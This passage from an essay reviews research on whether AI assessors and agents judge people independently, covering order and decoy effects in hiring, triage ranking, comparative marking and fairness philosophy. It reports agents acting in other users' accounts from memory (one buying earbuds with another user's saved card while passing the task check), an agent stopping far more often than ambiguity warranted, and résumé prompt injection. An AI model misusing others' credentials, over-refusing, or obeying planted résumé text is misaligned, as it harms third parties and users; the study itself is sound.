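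That rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In the simplest set-up, 78 of 300 runs had a wrong target. The published percentages imply that 25 of these came from requests with no single right target, where the agent had to guess because it couldn't ask. Another 40 came from tasks that depended on dates, such as rescheduling one of several similar events. When people or objects shared a name, the error rate was 20%.

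Two other set-ups let the agent stop and ask. The agent never chose a wrong target in either, but it completed only 26–32% of tasks. In one of them, it stopped in 68% of runs, although only about 8% of the requests were ambiguous.

Agents with shared memory can also act on a fact that is no longer linked to the person it belongs to. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested this with login details in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They replaced one of the current user's passwords in the agent's memory with another user's valid password and varied the wording around it. The table shows in how many of 35 runs each model acted in the other person's account.

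| Model | Record without owner | Record with owner tag at the end | Past-session note without owner | Same note naming owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The two kinds of past-session note differ only in whether they name the owner. Across these tasks and an earlier set, adding the name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. A tag at the end of a record worked much less reliably, and much of the misuse returned when a note named the wrong owner.

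These were stress tests, and misuse was rare under more ordinary conditions. When memory held everyone's logins, a search returned another user's details for 85% of the apps the tasks required, but DeepSeek acted in another person's account in at most 3 of 60 runs, even when the notes presented the details as facts about the current user. In the stress test, putting the user's own password next to the other person's reduced misuse from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to 0 for Sonnet. The risk seems greatest when the right fact is missing and the model has one that doesn't say whom it concerns. For example, a model could wrongly apply an unlabelled note about a penicillin allergy to a patient whose own allergy field is blank.

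Checking whether the agent completed its task doesn't reliably catch these errors. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using somebody else's account. In one of them, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card.

### Mix-ups between patients or applicants

There is very little evidence on how often models confuse separate patients, applicants or case files, even in simulations. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) includes two relevant tasks among its 41, and reports three runs of each task for 19 models. In one, two patients at a simulated clinic have similar names, and the agent must reply on the right ticket without revealing the other patient's data. In the other, two customer accounts look alike.

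The results are reported only for groups of tasks, so they don't give a rate for either mix-up. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had no violations in 15 runs on patient tickets, so neither confused the two patients in its three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had violations in 12 of 18 runs on refunds and orders, but most of the tasks in that group test for other failures, such as promising a refund without approval.

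In real clinics, the closest evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) summarises feedback from users of one such system, who repeatedly complained that it confused patients' histories with those of their caregivers. These are probably binding errors, since both people's histories can come up in one consultation. This feedback can't be used to estimate an error rate, because users report only the mistakes they notice. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, counted how often a model assigned speech to the wrong speaker, but they too studied people within one conversation.

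A scribe can invent a false fact in a patient's notes rather than take it from another patient's file. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three scribes in use, describes a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording. One scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The scribe had no access to patient records, so it must have invented the allergy. A study of mix-ups would have to separate such inventions from binding errors by checking whether the false fact appears in the file of another patient in the same context.

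### Instructions from somebody else's file

Files can contain instructions as well as facts. One student's file might include an instruction to ignore spelling mistakes because the student is dyslexic, and a model might then ignore them for the whole class. In the nearest experiment, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (*Learning from Others, Acting for You*, 2026) let agents see other users' personal preferences, labelled each one with its source, and told the agents not to apply them to the current user. An audit of failed tasks found that the agents sometimes applied them anyway.

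Labels therefore seem to work less well here than in So and colleagues' past-session notes, possibly because a password visibly belongs to a particular username, while a code-formatting preference could be anybody's. Access to other people's preferences didn't improve results either. Qwen 3.6-27B succeeded on 25.9% of delivery, shopping and travel tasks with that access, and on 29.1% with only general lessons from other users' tasks.

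An applicant who plants text in their own file to influence the model can also change the outcome for others, since one person can rise in a ranking only if someone else falls. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings of ten résumés by GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 were generally most vulnerable when the applicants were close in quality and few of them included such text.

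## Choosing, ranking and triage, where comparison is the task

The hospital has only one nursing post, so if several applicants reach 14, the ward manager still has to choose between them. G's chance of getting the job then depends on who else applied. A model that helps with this choice can't be independent in the original sense, because G has to drop a place when somebody better applies. It can still be consistent in other ways, which matter to the people it ranks.

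### Three kinds of consistency

Order invariance applies to choices as well as scores. Suppose the manager asks about three applicants, A, B and C. A model breaks order invariance if, between A and B, it chooses whoever's file comes first.

Transitivity means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A also ranks above C. A model can break it with a rule that looks sensible. Suppose it compares two applicants at a time and picks the one who is better on more of these requirements:

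| Requirement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Communication | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Teamwork | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on clinical skill and communication, B beats C on clinical skill and teamwork, and C beats A on communication and teamwork, so no ranking fits all three comparisons.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding C to the pool doesn't reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose A has 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, while B has 6 and 3. The model rates each person by Parducci's range value, which runs from 0 for the lowest in the pool to 1 for the highest, and gives clinical decision-making 1.2 times the weight of patient care. B wins by 1.2 to 1. Then C applies, with 2 years and 5 years. The lowest figure for clinical decision-making is now 2, so A's range value there rises from 0 to (3 − 2)/(6 − 2)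 = 0.25. A's total becomes 1.2 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.3, while B's stays at 1.2. C has less experience than A in both areas and can't win, but C's application changes the winner from B to A.

A model that scored each file in a separate prompt and then sorted the scores would have all three properties, except where noise or ties affected the order.

### When an extra candidate changes the choice

The years of experience in the last example come from a prompt in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs, each with two equally important qualifications. In one condition, the models chose between two candidates who were each better on one qualification. The other condition added a decoy, who was worse than one of the two (the target) on both qualifications. The researchers averaged over every order of the candidates,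 so position can't explain the results.

Adding a person to the pool should never make somebody already in it more likely to be chosen. Yet the decoy raised the target's chances for all six jobs in GPT-3.5 and for five of six in GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Decoys who were worse than the other candidate helped that candidate instead. Even applicants without a work permit, whom the employer couldn't hire, changed some choices, although less consistently. A warning in the prompt didn't remove the bias.

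This gives applicants a reason to send a second, weaker CV under a false name. An old CV left in the recruiter's database could have the same effect by accident. But both models are long outdated, and each candidate's description included little more than two qualifications, so the size of the effect with current models and full applications is uncertain.

### Which position helps

Several experiments show that the order of the files affects choices between people, but who benefits varies between experiments. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb created 210 résumés for 14 roles. They removed up to three required qualifications from a basic résumé or added up to three preferred ones, so they knew which version was meant to be stronger. The stronger résumé was 58% more likely to be chosen by Nemotron-3-Ultra when it was listed second rather than first, and 45% more likely with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.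 In lists of four, the strongest résumé did better the later it appeared.

When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half of the time. The models could also declare a tie, so this doesn't support Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had twenty models choose between two people in cases such as promotions, mortgages and organ transplants. The models picked the first-listed person in 57.2% of 23,983 decisions. This preference was slightly larger than their preference for women, whom they picked 56.4% of the time in the same data. If swapping the files changes nothing but their order, a swap would change at least 14% of decisions (57.2 − 42.8). Order made little or no difference when the person chosen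 would suffer, for example through a layoff or deportation.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is a preregistered audit of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, using 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage. Some of the requests asked for a ranking of four people, with ties allowed. When the applications varied in quality, the person listed first gained an average of 0.11 places. The position effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender in those rankings, but the difference was well within the margin of error. When the four files were identical except for a name or a hobby, the models tied them every time.

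The audit's main purpose was to test whether models treat racial groups differently when ranking people than when rating them one at a time. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had suggested that models favour minority applicants in ratings but penalise some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in that benchmark, but the lending and triage data weren't.

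Order also affects the marking of children's writing. No More Marking, an organisation that sells comparative marking to schools, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make 398 choices between pairs of stories by ten-year-olds. When the researchers swapped the order of each pair, 23% of the choices changed, and the model favoured the story that came second. Human judges, by contrast, chose the left-hand script in 51% of 37 million decisions.

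Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because 51% is a net preference and 23% is a flip rate. Suppose a teacher chose the left script regardless of which story was there in an eighth of pairs, and the right script in another eighth. Swapping the scripts would change which story the teacher chose in a quarter of pairs, but the teacher would still choose the left script half the time. A fair comparison would need a swap test on teachers too.

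| Study | Choice | Ties allowed | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Judge You?* | Two résumés | Yes | Second |
| Rozado | Two people, favourable outcome | No | First |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Four applications | Yes | First |
| No More Marking | Two stories | No | Second |

One reason for order effects is that a model may have no other way to express indifference. According to *Utility Engineering* (2025), a model that must choose between two equally good options may always answer "A", whichever option has that label. Averaging the answers from both orders turns such cases into a 50–50 split, and the averaged answers predicted the models' other choices better than answers from one order. Indifference can explain why order matters more when two people are closely matched, but not why one model defaults to the first person and another to the second. The table also shows no simple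 link between which position a model favors and whether it could declare a tie.

Rozado's unfavourable cases count against two simple explanations of the preference for the first person. If models tended to name whoever came first, that person should have been laid off more often. If the first person merely looked better to them, the second should have been laid off more often. Neither person was laid off much more often than the other, though the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

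The prompts may matter too. No More Marking's model listed the features of both stories before it decided, so it had probably written about the second story last. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also asks for a short justification first, and two versions of its prompt warn the model against favouring the first candidate, which could push it too far towards the second. But the studies also used different models and files, so only an experiment that gave the same models the same pairs under each prompt could show which difference matters.

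Rozado recommends averaging several decisions with the candidates in random order. This removes a general advantage for one slot, but if the model chooses A in one order and B in the other, the manager still doesn't know whom to hire. That result is best treated as a tie, and the manager needs some other way to break it.

### Circular rankings in triage

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity on the records of real people. Three small models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) judged which of two households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis was more vulnerable, or which of two patients in a Boston emergency department should be seen first.

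The researchers counted circular triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In every other triple, one person beats the other two. Somebody who wins s comparisons is that person in s(s − 1)/2 triples. With n people and every pair compared, the number of circular triples is therefore

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

where the sum covers everybody. The coefficient of consistency is

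ζ = 1 − T/T_max

where T_max is the largest number of circular triples possible for that many people. Suppose five applicants win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Of their ten triples, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 are not circular, so two are. The maximum for five people is 5, so ζ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The models' average ζ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. In a large group, the share of circular triples is about (1 − ζ)/4, so roughly 2–5% of triples were circular, compared with 25% for a judge who flips a coin. If three households form a circle and there is only one flat, who gets it depends on the software that turns the choices into a ranking. Some of the circles may come from position preferences, since the researchers randomized the order of the two records each time.

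A model can be consistent within one set of comparisons and still produce different rankings from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For families seeking housing, Llama had fewer circular preferences than Qwen (ζ of 0.87 against 0.79), but its rankings varied more between runs (τ of 0.88 against 0.93). For emergency patients, τ was about 0.90 in all three models, so about 5% of pairs changed order. Each run used a different random 40% of the possible pairs, so some of those changes come from the choice of pairs rather than from the model changing its answers.

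Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triples stayed about the same as they included more people. They infer that the models' mistakes aren't concentrated on people who are nearly equal, because in a standard model where they are, the share falls as the group grows. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the full one, and a random subset has the same expected share of circular triples whatever its size, so the result is weak evidence about where the mistakes are.

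Neither measure shows whether a ranking is right. A model that always put households in alphabetical order would get a perfect score on both.

### From pairwise choices to a scale

In the 1920s, the American psychometrician Louis Thurstone worked out how choices between pairs can produce a scale. He assumed that every item has some underlying quality but that a judge's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. The further apart two essays are in quality, the more reliably the better one wins. The related Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that A beats B as

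P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the qualities of the two essays. If A beats B 73% of the time, the gap a − b is 1. If B also beats C 73% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2, and A should beat C 88% of the time. In practice, software works backwards from many choices to the scores that make those choices most likely, so no essay has to meet all the others. If each essay appears first as often as second, a general preference for one position should largely cancel out.

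The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every essay's score changes no probability. The choices can therefore show which essay is better but not whether either deserves to pass. Setting a pass mark requires an outside reference point, such as a few essays whose grades are already known. No More Marking links its assessments to one another so that schools can compare scores over time.

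The case for this method is that people find comparison easier than absolute judgment. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* illustrates this with an online game about shades of purple. Most players get fewer than half the answers right when they judge the shades one at a time, but get them all right when they compare two. One reader objected that nobody has learned what "purple number 4" looks like, whereas teachers have spent years learning what good writing looks like.

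No More Marking first had models mark each essay by itself, then switched to having them compare essays. It reports that the models made baffling errors when marking essays individually, but gives no error rate. In its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, which covers about 70,000 pieces by pupils at 177 British secondary schools, the AI judges agreed with 83% of 133,983 decisions by teachers, about as often as teachers usually agree with each other. The organisation now recommends that AI make 90% of the judgments, and advertises that this cuts the time to mark 30 essays from two hours to six minutes.

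These are a seller's figures for its own product. The 83% includes pairs in which one piece is obviously better. No More Marking also didn't publish a new swap test alongside that figure, so we can't tell whether the preference for the second script that it found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet has gone away.

### Sorting patients' messages by urgency

*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether comparison improves on single judgments. The task was to put the most urgent patient messages at the top of a doctor's inbox. The 1,569 messages came from a medical forum on Reddit, a US hospital, and clinicians who wrote invented ones. In one method, a model read each message alone and assigned it to one of six levels of urgency. In the other, it compared every pair of messages in both orders, and the messages with the most wins went to the top.

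The table shows how well each method sorted an inbox of about 30 messages, with the score for single messages first and for pairs second. The score is higher when urgent messages are near the top and lower when they are near the bottom. "Trained" models had extra training for the method they used.

| Model | Reddit | Invented | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 0.49 → 0.38 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
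| Qwen3-32B | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.40 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.59 |
| MedGemma 27B, trained | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.27 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.57 → 0.73 | – |

Across all the systems tested, the best pairwise scores were 0.77, 0.73 and 0.77, compared with 0.62, 0.57 and 0.66 for single messages. So the best results came from pairs, but only after training. Without it, comparison helped in six of nine cases and made the sorting clearly worse in others. (The 15- and 16-point gains in the abstract compare trained 8-billion-parameter models with untrained ones, not pairs with single messages.)

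Having only six levels also hurt the single-message method, because many messages tied and chance decided their order. A score from 0 to 100 might have done better. In *Can AI Judge You?*, removing one required qualification lowered MiniMax-M3's 0–100 score in 86% of roles but changed its yes/no decision in only 7%. These finer scores don't require comparing résumés, so they can't depend on which file came first.

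Comparing messages in pairs also takes many more calls to the model. An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs, so reading each pair in both orders takes 870 calls instead of 30. Gatto and colleagues argue that this is practical because the software can sort an inbox overnight and reuse old comparisons when a new message arrives.

Gatto and colleagues chose pairs partly because clinicians disagree about what counts as "urgent", and a model can pick which of two patients is worse off without settling that. But someone still has to judge each message against a fixed standard to know who needs an ambulance, because the most urgent of 30 messages may be a request for stronger hay fever tablets one day, while the fifth most urgent may describe a heart attack on another. A patient with a minor complaint can also stay at the bottom of the list indefinitely if more urgent messages keep arriving, so they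 suggest that a real system should account for waiting time.

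## Is independence the right norm?

When an assessor judges people against a fixed standard instead of ranking them, as the ward manager does with the threshold of 14, the case for independence is a short argument:

1. A person assessed against a standard is owed a verdict that depends on whether they meet it.
2. Who else was in the prompt has no bearing on whether they meet it.
3. So the verdict should not vary with who else was in the prompt.

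The argument for judging each person independently is weaker when there are too few posts for everyone who deserves one, when another person's file contains relevant evidence, or when people judge better by seeing several candidates together.

### What a person is owed

In a 1974 paper, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on what others can claim, from noncomparative justice, where it depends only on facts about that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Justice* illustrates the difference with a pie. To work out how large a slice John should get, we need to know how many other people have a claim to the pie, unless somebody has already promised him all of it.

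A driving test is noncomparative in this sense. It is criterion-referenced, meaning that the examiner judges each learner against a fixed standard, so a learner who drives safely passes even if everyone else drives better. A prize for the best driver would be norm-referenced, because it depends on how each driver compares with the others. The threshold of 14 works like the driving test. If G's application merits a 14, she has a claim to a place on the shortlist, however good J's application is.

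Feinberg accepted that information about others may lead us to withhold what a person is due, but held that "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due" (quoted in Thomas 2012, *Giving Each Person Her Due*). So if the hospital can interview only two people, the manager may leave G out because two others scored higher, but shouldn't lower G's score from 15 to 13 because of them.

Even someone who thinks justice is always comparative should object to a batch's influence on scores. If two equally good nurses apply for a post, and one gets a 13 in a prompt with J while the other gets a 15 in a weaker batch, the hospital has treated equal applicants unequally. The proper comparison group, if there is one, is everyone who applied for the post, not the nine people who happened to be in the same prompt.

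A perfect assessor would be independent, because it would give everyone the verdict they are owed in every context, but it doesn't follow that an imperfect assessor improves by becoming independent. Suppose G deserves a place, and one model rejects her in every possible batch while another accepts her in 80% of them. Only the first model judges her independently, but she would be better off with the second. This matters in practice, because batched verdicts sometimes match human labels more often than single ones do. To defend independence in an imperfect assessor, we need a further reason, such as the idea that it is unfair in itself for a decision to depend on luck.

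### Scarce posts and beds

The first premise works best when one person can meet the standard without taking anything from anybody else. But Thomas describes a civil servant who decides each welfare claim on its own merits and pays out so much that the programme is bankrupt after the first thousand claimants. Each decision may look right by itself, but the civil servant has ignored everybody else with a claim on the same budget.

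Sometimes the two kinds of justice conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several people deserve an academic honour about equally, but there are fewer honours than candidates. Honouring only some is unfair to the others, who are about as deserving. Honouring nobody treats them all alike, but gives each less than they deserve. Changing how the candidates are assessed can't solve this, because there would still be too few honours.

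An assessor can still judge how good each application is separately from deciding who gets the post. The manager can score everyone independently first and compare the scores afterwards. G then learns that she earned a 15 and lost to somebody better, which will help her decide whether to apply again. The hospital also learns whether it turned away one good nurse or five, which it would want to know before deciding how many posts to fund next year.

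Some standards are comparative. If a university gives a prize to the best student in a graduating class, no one can tell who deserves it by reading one student's work. But each student should be compared with the whole class. If a model marks thirty students in three batches of ten and adjusts its standard to each batch, the best student in a strong batch could lose the prize to a weaker student in another. So even a norm-referenced assessment needs scores that mean the same thing in every batch.

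### When other people's answers are evidence

The second premise fails if other people's work shows that something is wrong with the standard. Suppose a teacher is marking an exam, and a student has answered one question as if it asked something else. The student may have misread the question, or the question may be unclear. Other students' answers can show which is more likely.

Suppose 5% of the teacher's questions are unclear. When a question is unclear, 60% of students take it in the unintended way, and when it is clear, 5% do. After one such answer, the probability that the question is unclear is

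(0.05 × 0.6)/(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.39.

If the next student reads it the same way, and the two worked separately, the probability rises to 0.88. A third such answer raises it to 0.99. A teacher who saw only one answer would probably mark it wrong, but a teacher who saw all three should probably accept the other reading.

However, this doesn't justify letting the three students raise one another's marks inside a single prompt. If the model becomes more lenient only in the batch where it noticed the problem, a student in another batch will lose marks for the same answer. The teacher should correct the mark scheme, record the change and mark everyone's answer to question 4 again. The class's answers then affect the standard, but each student is marked only on their own answer, against the same standard as everyone else.

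We can add this to the amended definition of independence. Let e_i(c) again be the evidence about person i in context c, and let s(c) be the standard the assessor applies there. The condition becomes

Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′) whenever e_i(c) = e_i(c′) and s(c) = s(c′).

This condition alone is too weak. A model that silently raised its standard whenever J was in the batch would satisfy it, because s would differ between the batches. So the assessor also has to use one stated standard for everyone in the same competition or exam. A teacher can revise that standard after seeing the class, but can't use a different one for each prompt.

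The teacher can check for copying separately from the marking, so copied essays don't require a change of standard. A student accused of copying should be able to see the other essay and respond, which isn't possible if the model lowers the mark without saying why.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Seeing other applicants can also help an assessor who doesn't know what a normal application looks like. In Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 but had written only 10 KY programs, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, and they all stated the salary they would pay.

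| Candidate | Salary when seen alone | Salary when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 4.9, 10 programs | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| Grades 3.0, 70 programs | $26,800 | $33,200 |

The students knew what a good grade average was at their own university, but most had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. When they saw one candidate alone, they relied mainly on the grades. Seeing both candidates showed them that one had seven times as much experience, which raised that candidate's salary by $6,400. The $2,000 difference in the joint condition wasn't statistically significant, but the change between the two conditions was.

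A serious objection to judging people separately is that an isolated judgment can be independent and still give too little weight to what matters most for the job. Hsee (1998) found a similar problem with sets of dishes. People who saw only one set valued 24 intact pieces more than a set that had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. A ward manager who judges applications separately could make the same mistake, rating an applicant who gives seven good examples of patient care and one weak one below an applicant who gives only five of the same good examples.

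Comparison only partly solves the problem, because it shows that 70 programs is more than 10 but not whether 70 is enough. The same candidate might have looked inexperienced next to somebody who had written 300. The students needed to know how many programs a competent KY programmer usually writes, and an employer can find that out without comparing the two candidates.

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested whether such information is enough. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant called Jane from 0 to 10 based on her score in an unfamiliar foreign exam. Each student saw only one score. The table shows the average ratings.

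| What the students knew about the exam | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Without any information about the exam, the students barely distinguished the worst possible score from the best. Once they knew the range, they distinguished all four scores, although none of them saw another applicant. In a study of CD players, knowing the range also made people's offers for the worse-sounding player nearly independent of whether they saw a better one. People who didn't know the range of sound quality on the market offered $256 for the worse player when they saw it alone, but $204 when they saw it next to the better one. People who knew the range offered $177 when they saw it alone and $186 when they saw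 both. The offer for the better player was $222 either way.

So one reply to the objection is to give every candidate the same stated comparison group. If an applicant writes that she arranged 40 patient discharges a month, the manager can tell the model the usual range for nurses on similar wards, and put the same figures in every prompt. The range should come from a large and relevant group. A 20-point difference on an admissions test looks bigger if people think scores run from 550 to 650 than if they think scores run from 400 to 800. If the manager took the range from the ten applications in the prompt, G's score would again depend on the other nine applicants.

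Models may need this kind of help too. Marks and Vollberg's models often gave extreme ratings to small sums of money when they were shown one sum at a time. But that doesn't show that models lack information about the range of job applications, since their training data probably included a great many.

### Joint evaluation and gender stereotypes

An assessor who knows too little about a candidate might also fall back on a stereotype. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, tested whether comparison reduces this. They first had some students do two rounds of a maths task, which was to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, or of a word-search task. Men and women did about equally well on both. In the second stage, 554 students played employers and earned $1 for every answer that their chosen employee got right in the second round. (Eighty of these students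 also served as employees.)

The employers knew each candidate's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. In separate evaluation, an employer saw one candidate and could either hire that person or take somebody at random from the pool. In joint evaluation, the employer saw a man and a woman, one with a score of 10 and the other with a 9, and could hire either one or take somebody at random. The table shows how often employers hired each of two candidates for the maths task.

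| Candidate | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

When employers evaluated candidates separately, they preferred the weaker man. When they evaluated the two together, they almost never hired him, and 40% chose to hire somebody at random. Part of the drop comes from having three options instead of two, but choosing among the options by chance would have reduced his share only from 50% to 33%. Across both tasks, 51% of employers hired a candidate with a below-average score in separate evaluation, compared with 8% in joint evaluation.

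The experiment is better evidence that comparison draws attention to performance than that it removes stereotypes. When Bohnet and colleagues estimated both effects in one model, only the change in the influence of performance was statistically significant. In the word-search task, employers already favoured better performers when judging a single candidate. The candidates in a pair always had different scores, so the experiment can't show what happens when a man and a woman perform equally well.

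Bohnet and colleagues suggest that a second candidate can correct a false belief about a group. Suppose an employer thinks that men average 11 on the maths task and women average 9, but is very unsure about it. In a version of their model, the employer's uncertainty about this one-point advantage over the average has a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as the noise in an individual score. After seeing only a woman who scored 10, the employer halves the supposed advantage to 0.5 points. After also seeing a man who scored 9, the employer reduces it to

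(1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0.

The man's score then helps the woman, even though he has nothing to do with her ability. This happens only because the employer began with a false belief about her. It would be better to correct that belief for every candidate than to rely on each woman being compared with a weak man. The calculation also assumes the man was drawn at random from the pool. If somebody picked him to make the woman look good, his score is not evidence about men in general.

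In a smaller version of the experiment, Bohnet and colleagues told 50 employers a candidate's second-round score on the maths task, which would determine the employers' pay. Although these employers saw only one candidate, 41% hired the woman and 35% hired the man. So better evidence about one person may prevent the bias as well as comparison does. The employers in the main experiment knew the pool average but still preferred the man. A general comparison figure like this helps an assessor understand a score, but it doesn't show how well the score predicts a person's future work.

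There is little reason yet to expect the same difference in language models. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit found no sign that models' treatment of racial groups changes when they rank applicants instead of rating each one alone. A hospital worried about stereotypes can test for them directly instead of assuming that batching will help.

### Treating like cases alike

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justice is the opposite of arbitrariness, and cases that are alike in the relevant ways should be treated alike. This supports the view that a verdict on one person shouldn't depend on who else is in the same context. But it also suggests an objection to independence, because an assessor may have to see two cases together to notice that they are alike.

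The objection is strong for human markers. A teacher who becomes stricter during the evening won't notice by reading one more essay, but might notice by rereading an early essay next to a late one. A model that gets each essay in a separate prompt doesn't get tired, and apart from noise it gives identical essays the same mark. But if two students make the same argument, one in fluent English and the other in awkward English, the model might give the fluent essay a higher mark even though the mark scheme ignores style. That mistake is easier to see when the essays are side by side.

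Comparison can reveal such a mistake, but it can't show which of the two marks is wrong. Two essays are alike only by some standard, which here is a mark scheme that counts the argument and not the style. If the teacher only wanted equal marks, failing both students would work as well as passing both. The teacher should go back to the mark scheme, decide what the argument is worth and give both students that mark. If the model has marked other awkwardly written essays too harshly, the teacher should correct those marks too.

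The assessor can judge each person first and compare the verdicts afterwards. If two verdicts are inconsistent, it can reopen both cases. Unlike ordinary batching, this lets people see what changed and why. If the model gives G a 13 after reading J's application in a batch, nobody knows whether it found a real weakness in G's application or raised its standard.

### Arbitrary but unbiased

Suppose the influence of neighbours is random, favours no race or gender, and helps as many people as it harms. G misses the shortlist because of the batch she was in, but another nurse gets onto it for the same reason. It isn't obvious that the hospital has wronged anybody.

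The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision by an employer or lender generally doesn't wrong the person it affects. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, the decision wrongs an applicant only if something entitled the applicant to predictability, such as a promise to use certain criteria. If it means that no rule governed the decision, the complaint doesn't apply to algorithms, because they follow rules. If it means that the decision didn't serve the employer's own aims, the employer mainly harms its own interests, and applicants have no general right to an employer that pursues those interests efficiently.

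By this last definition, batching may not be arbitrary, because it saves money and an employer could reasonably accept a few more mistakes in return. Creel and Hellman do think that a decision wrongs someone if it rests on a bad reason, such as race. They also object when many employers use the same algorithm and it excludes the same people everywhere. One of their remedies is to choose at random between several models that perform about equally well, so that nobody is rejected every time.

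Chance differences between batches could have a similar effect. Suppose ten hospitals use the same model, and on average it wrongly rejects 20% of qualified nurses. If it always rejects the same 20%, those nurses never reach a shortlist. If instead each qualified nurse has a 20% chance of rejection in each batch, independently of the other batches, the chance that all ten hospitals reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but the second spreads the harm over more nurses. In practice the harm would be spread less evenly, because borderline applicants run most of the risk.

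*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, takes the opposite view of consequential decisions. It argues that people are entitled to similar decisions unless there is a reason to treat them differently, and that an arbitrary decision about something important disrespects the person, though it accepts that private companies are often legally free to make one. The chance to try another employer does little to change this. Inconsistent decisions also make it harder for people to plan. A nurse who gets a 13 can't tell whether she should take another course or just apply again next week.

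In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that a hiring tool can harm applicants even if it treats every group equally. In one example, a video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after somebody digitally added a bookshelf to the background. The bookshelf is irrelevant to the job, just as J's application is irrelevant to G's ability. Narayanan thinks the main harm is that such tools demean people by making them work out what will raise their score. This applies less to batch effects, because G can't choose who else is in her batch.

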